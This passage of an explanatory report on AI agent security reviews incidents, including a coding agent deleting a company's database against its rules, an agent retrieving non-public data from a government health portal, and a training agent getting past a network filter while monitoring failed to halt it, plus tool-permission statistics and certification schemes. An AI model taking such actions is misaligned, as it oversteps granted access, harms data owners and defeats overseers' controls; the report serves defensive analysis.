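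The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, on the written rules in Cursor and in the company's own project: "Both safeguards failed simultaneously." The agent afterwards listed the rules it had broken, which the press called a confession. A model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the list is poor evidence of why the agent acted. It does suggest that the model had received the rules and deleted the database anyway. Both sets of rules were advisory, and PocketOS had no enforced controls to back them up.

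The most useful account comes from Railway, which hosted the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was working on something unrelated when it found a long-lived access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that its design made account-wide tokens the easiest to create.

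Railway's own protection also had a gap. A person who deleted a database through the website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. This was a failure of complete mediation. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable.

According to early reports, PocketOS lost about three months of data. Tom's Hardware later reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that Railway had recovered it. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion. The delay is a better safeguard than a more strongly worded rule because it doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions.

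Abdelwahab also says that because Railway's MCP server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." That is too strong. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found, not a tool that Railway had designed for agents, and a fixed set of tools doesn't remove such tokens from people's laptops.

Drift is a chat assistant from Salesloft that companies connect to their customer databases at Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The attackers did not need to trick a model to do this. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

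Each token was valid, so Salesforce treated the attackers' requests as the assistant's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend binding tokens to a cryptographic key, which would have made the stolen tokens useless unless the attackers had also stolen the key. A narrower scope would have reduced the data they could export, and a limit on the total number of records could have stopped the export early. A prompt-injection filter would not have helped, because the attackers did not need to send the assistant a prompt.

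The customers also couldn't fix the weakness themselves, because Salesloft stored the tokens for the assistant they had connected. The invoice company is in the same position with any outside service that holds a key to its vendor database, so its inventory should list those services along with its own agents.

### Two failures at a laboratory

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a live government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending. It turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.

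OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Still, a request to research a subject doesn't authorize anyone to take the owner's private files. An enforced limit on which outside systems the agent could contact, or a rule that stopped it after the first failed attempt, might have prevented the breach. The portal's access controls also failed, because they should have kept the files private regardless of who requested them.

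The detection record is worse than the breach itself:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves the data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
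| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI found the breach when it went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence was presumably already in its records. Logs that go unexamined for two months can help investigators afterwards, but they can't help anyone stop a breach as it happens.

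Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The invoice company could find itself in the agency's position, because other firms' agents can reach its systems too. It can't inspect those agents or rely on their operators to report a problem quickly, so its own logs have to show when an outsider reads files.

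On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run. Its task was to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. The agent reached a public chatbot and sent it questions, some of which contained clues from the task.

The harm seems to have been small, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI on what had gone wrong with its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe. The safety case assumed, wrongly, that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and also that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring produced an alert, which a person acknowledged, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff weren't sure whether it should have. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

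An invoice agent that can pay forty $5,000 invoices an hour could send out $500,000 in two and a half hours if the only safeguard were an alert. OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves" after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A company should test its stop button as part of normal operation, with a queue of pending payments, and measure how long it takes for the last payment to stop.

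OpenAI also said that its training signal had already correctly penalized this behaviour. The agent did it anyway, which supports Surapani and colleagues' view that training an agent to behave a certain way doesn't count as enforcement. OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run, paused other work with its most capable models, and added blocking controls at two independent layers.

The invoice company can't estimate from these two cases how often its own agent will misbehave, because a laboratory runs far more agents, some without the safeguards that customers get, and gives them hard search tasks that reward persistence. But the controls that failed were network filters, alerts and automatic stops, which companies also rely on and may have fewer people watching.

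### Agents' tools and permissions

The harm such failures could do elsewhere depends on what agents are able to do. The best independent figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which sorted 177,436 MCP tools into those that read information, those that reason about it and those that change something outside the model. The last group, action tools, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

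Only 36% of the published tools take actions, but developers download them far more often than their number suggests. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. Exact rules are harder to write for these tools than for a payment tool with typed fields.

Most of this activity is software development. It accounts for 90% of downloads of MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. Payments are still a small part, but the number of public servers that can make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

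Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download records, which leave out servers that run remotely and don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with one reading tool and nine writing tools therefore adds nine times as much to the action share as to the reading share, even if agents use only the reading tool. The trend is probably real, but the 65% doesn't measure the proportion of agents' calls that change something.

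The evidence on excess permissions is much weaker. Obsidian Security's *What Are Agentic Guardrails?* (2026) claims that 90% of agents in companies' online business software hold more permissions than their work requires, and that agents move 16 times more data than people. Obsidian sells agent security and gives no sample or method for either figure. It doesn't explain how it decided what an agent's work requires, or whether the second figure compares one agent with one person or all agents with all people. Moving more data also isn't evidence of excess permissions, because an agent whose job is to copy records would move more data than a person even if it had only the permissions it needed.

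Obsidian's explanation of how excess access arises is more useful than its percentages. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a user can build an agent that uses the builder's credentials for everyone who runs it. If the clerk's manager built an invoice assistant this way, the warehouse supervisor could ask it for vendors' bank details, which he couldn't see with his own login. A configuration check wouldn't reveal the problem, because every setting would look correct.

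Independent research also points to excess permissions among agents. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and colleagues, which found that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the computer they are on. The PocketOS token is another example. None of this shows whether 90% or 50% of agents have excess permissions.

Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed agents, and reports that 68% of these deployers restrict their agents, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. An agent can still do harm within ten steps, and PocketOS lost its database in one call. Like the traceability survey described earlier, this one depends on what people say about their own firms.

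The invoice company can check its agent's permissions without an industry average. It can list them, identify which ones the agent used over the past three months, and ask why the agent needs the rest. Some unused permissions will be justified, such as those for a task that comes up only at the end of the year.

### Standards and certification

A company that wants outside assurance will come across three names, which offer quite different things. OpenAI's guide refers readers to two of them, the AI Agent Standards Initiative and OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*.

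The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards body, runs the initiative. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has collected comments on agent security and published a summary to encourage common standards and protocols. The initiative doesn't check products, so a vendor can't truthfully claim that it has approved one. Stein used CAISI's classification of tools to separate reading from acting.

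OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, publishes a list of ten kinds of risk. They include attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of its tools, abuse of its identity or privileges, and harmful material in its memory. Companies can use the list to check whether they have overlooked a risk. But a vendor that advertises coverage of all ten has usually assessed its own product, and it might count a text filter as covering tool misuse even if the filter can't stop a payment.

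AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, comes closest to an inspection. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Outside auditors review a company's controls, and the scheme includes technical tests of the agent as well as documents. The certifier's stake in insurance gives it a good reason to look for failures that cost money, but like any certifier, it also has a reason to keep its customers.

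A certificate for a vendor's agent doesn't show that the invoice company's agent is safe. Auditors test a specific version and configuration, and the company may later connect a browser, widen a token's permissions or switch the policy engine to logging only.

A buyer would learn more from a public audit in which outsiders attack a commercial platform's enforcement and report what got through. The public material on AgentCore Policy and Agent 365 discussed earlier includes no such audit, only documentation, announcements and press coverage. The Agent Security Index still listed its laboratory tests as pending in November. The nearest examples are the outside tests of Claude Code's auto mode, but they examined a model's judgment about code, not whether a gateway can stop an agent from moving money.

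Vendors may have private reports that they show to customers. OpenAI suggests asking for past security audits before connecting a third-party service, and the invoice company should ask what the auditors attacked. A useful report would include the version and settings tested, the number of attempts, and whether the attackers could adapt. It should also cover stolen tokens, direct connections that skip the gateway, a policy engine that stops responding, and an order to stop while payments are waiting. For the payment limit, the auditors should also check the gateway's log against the bank statement.
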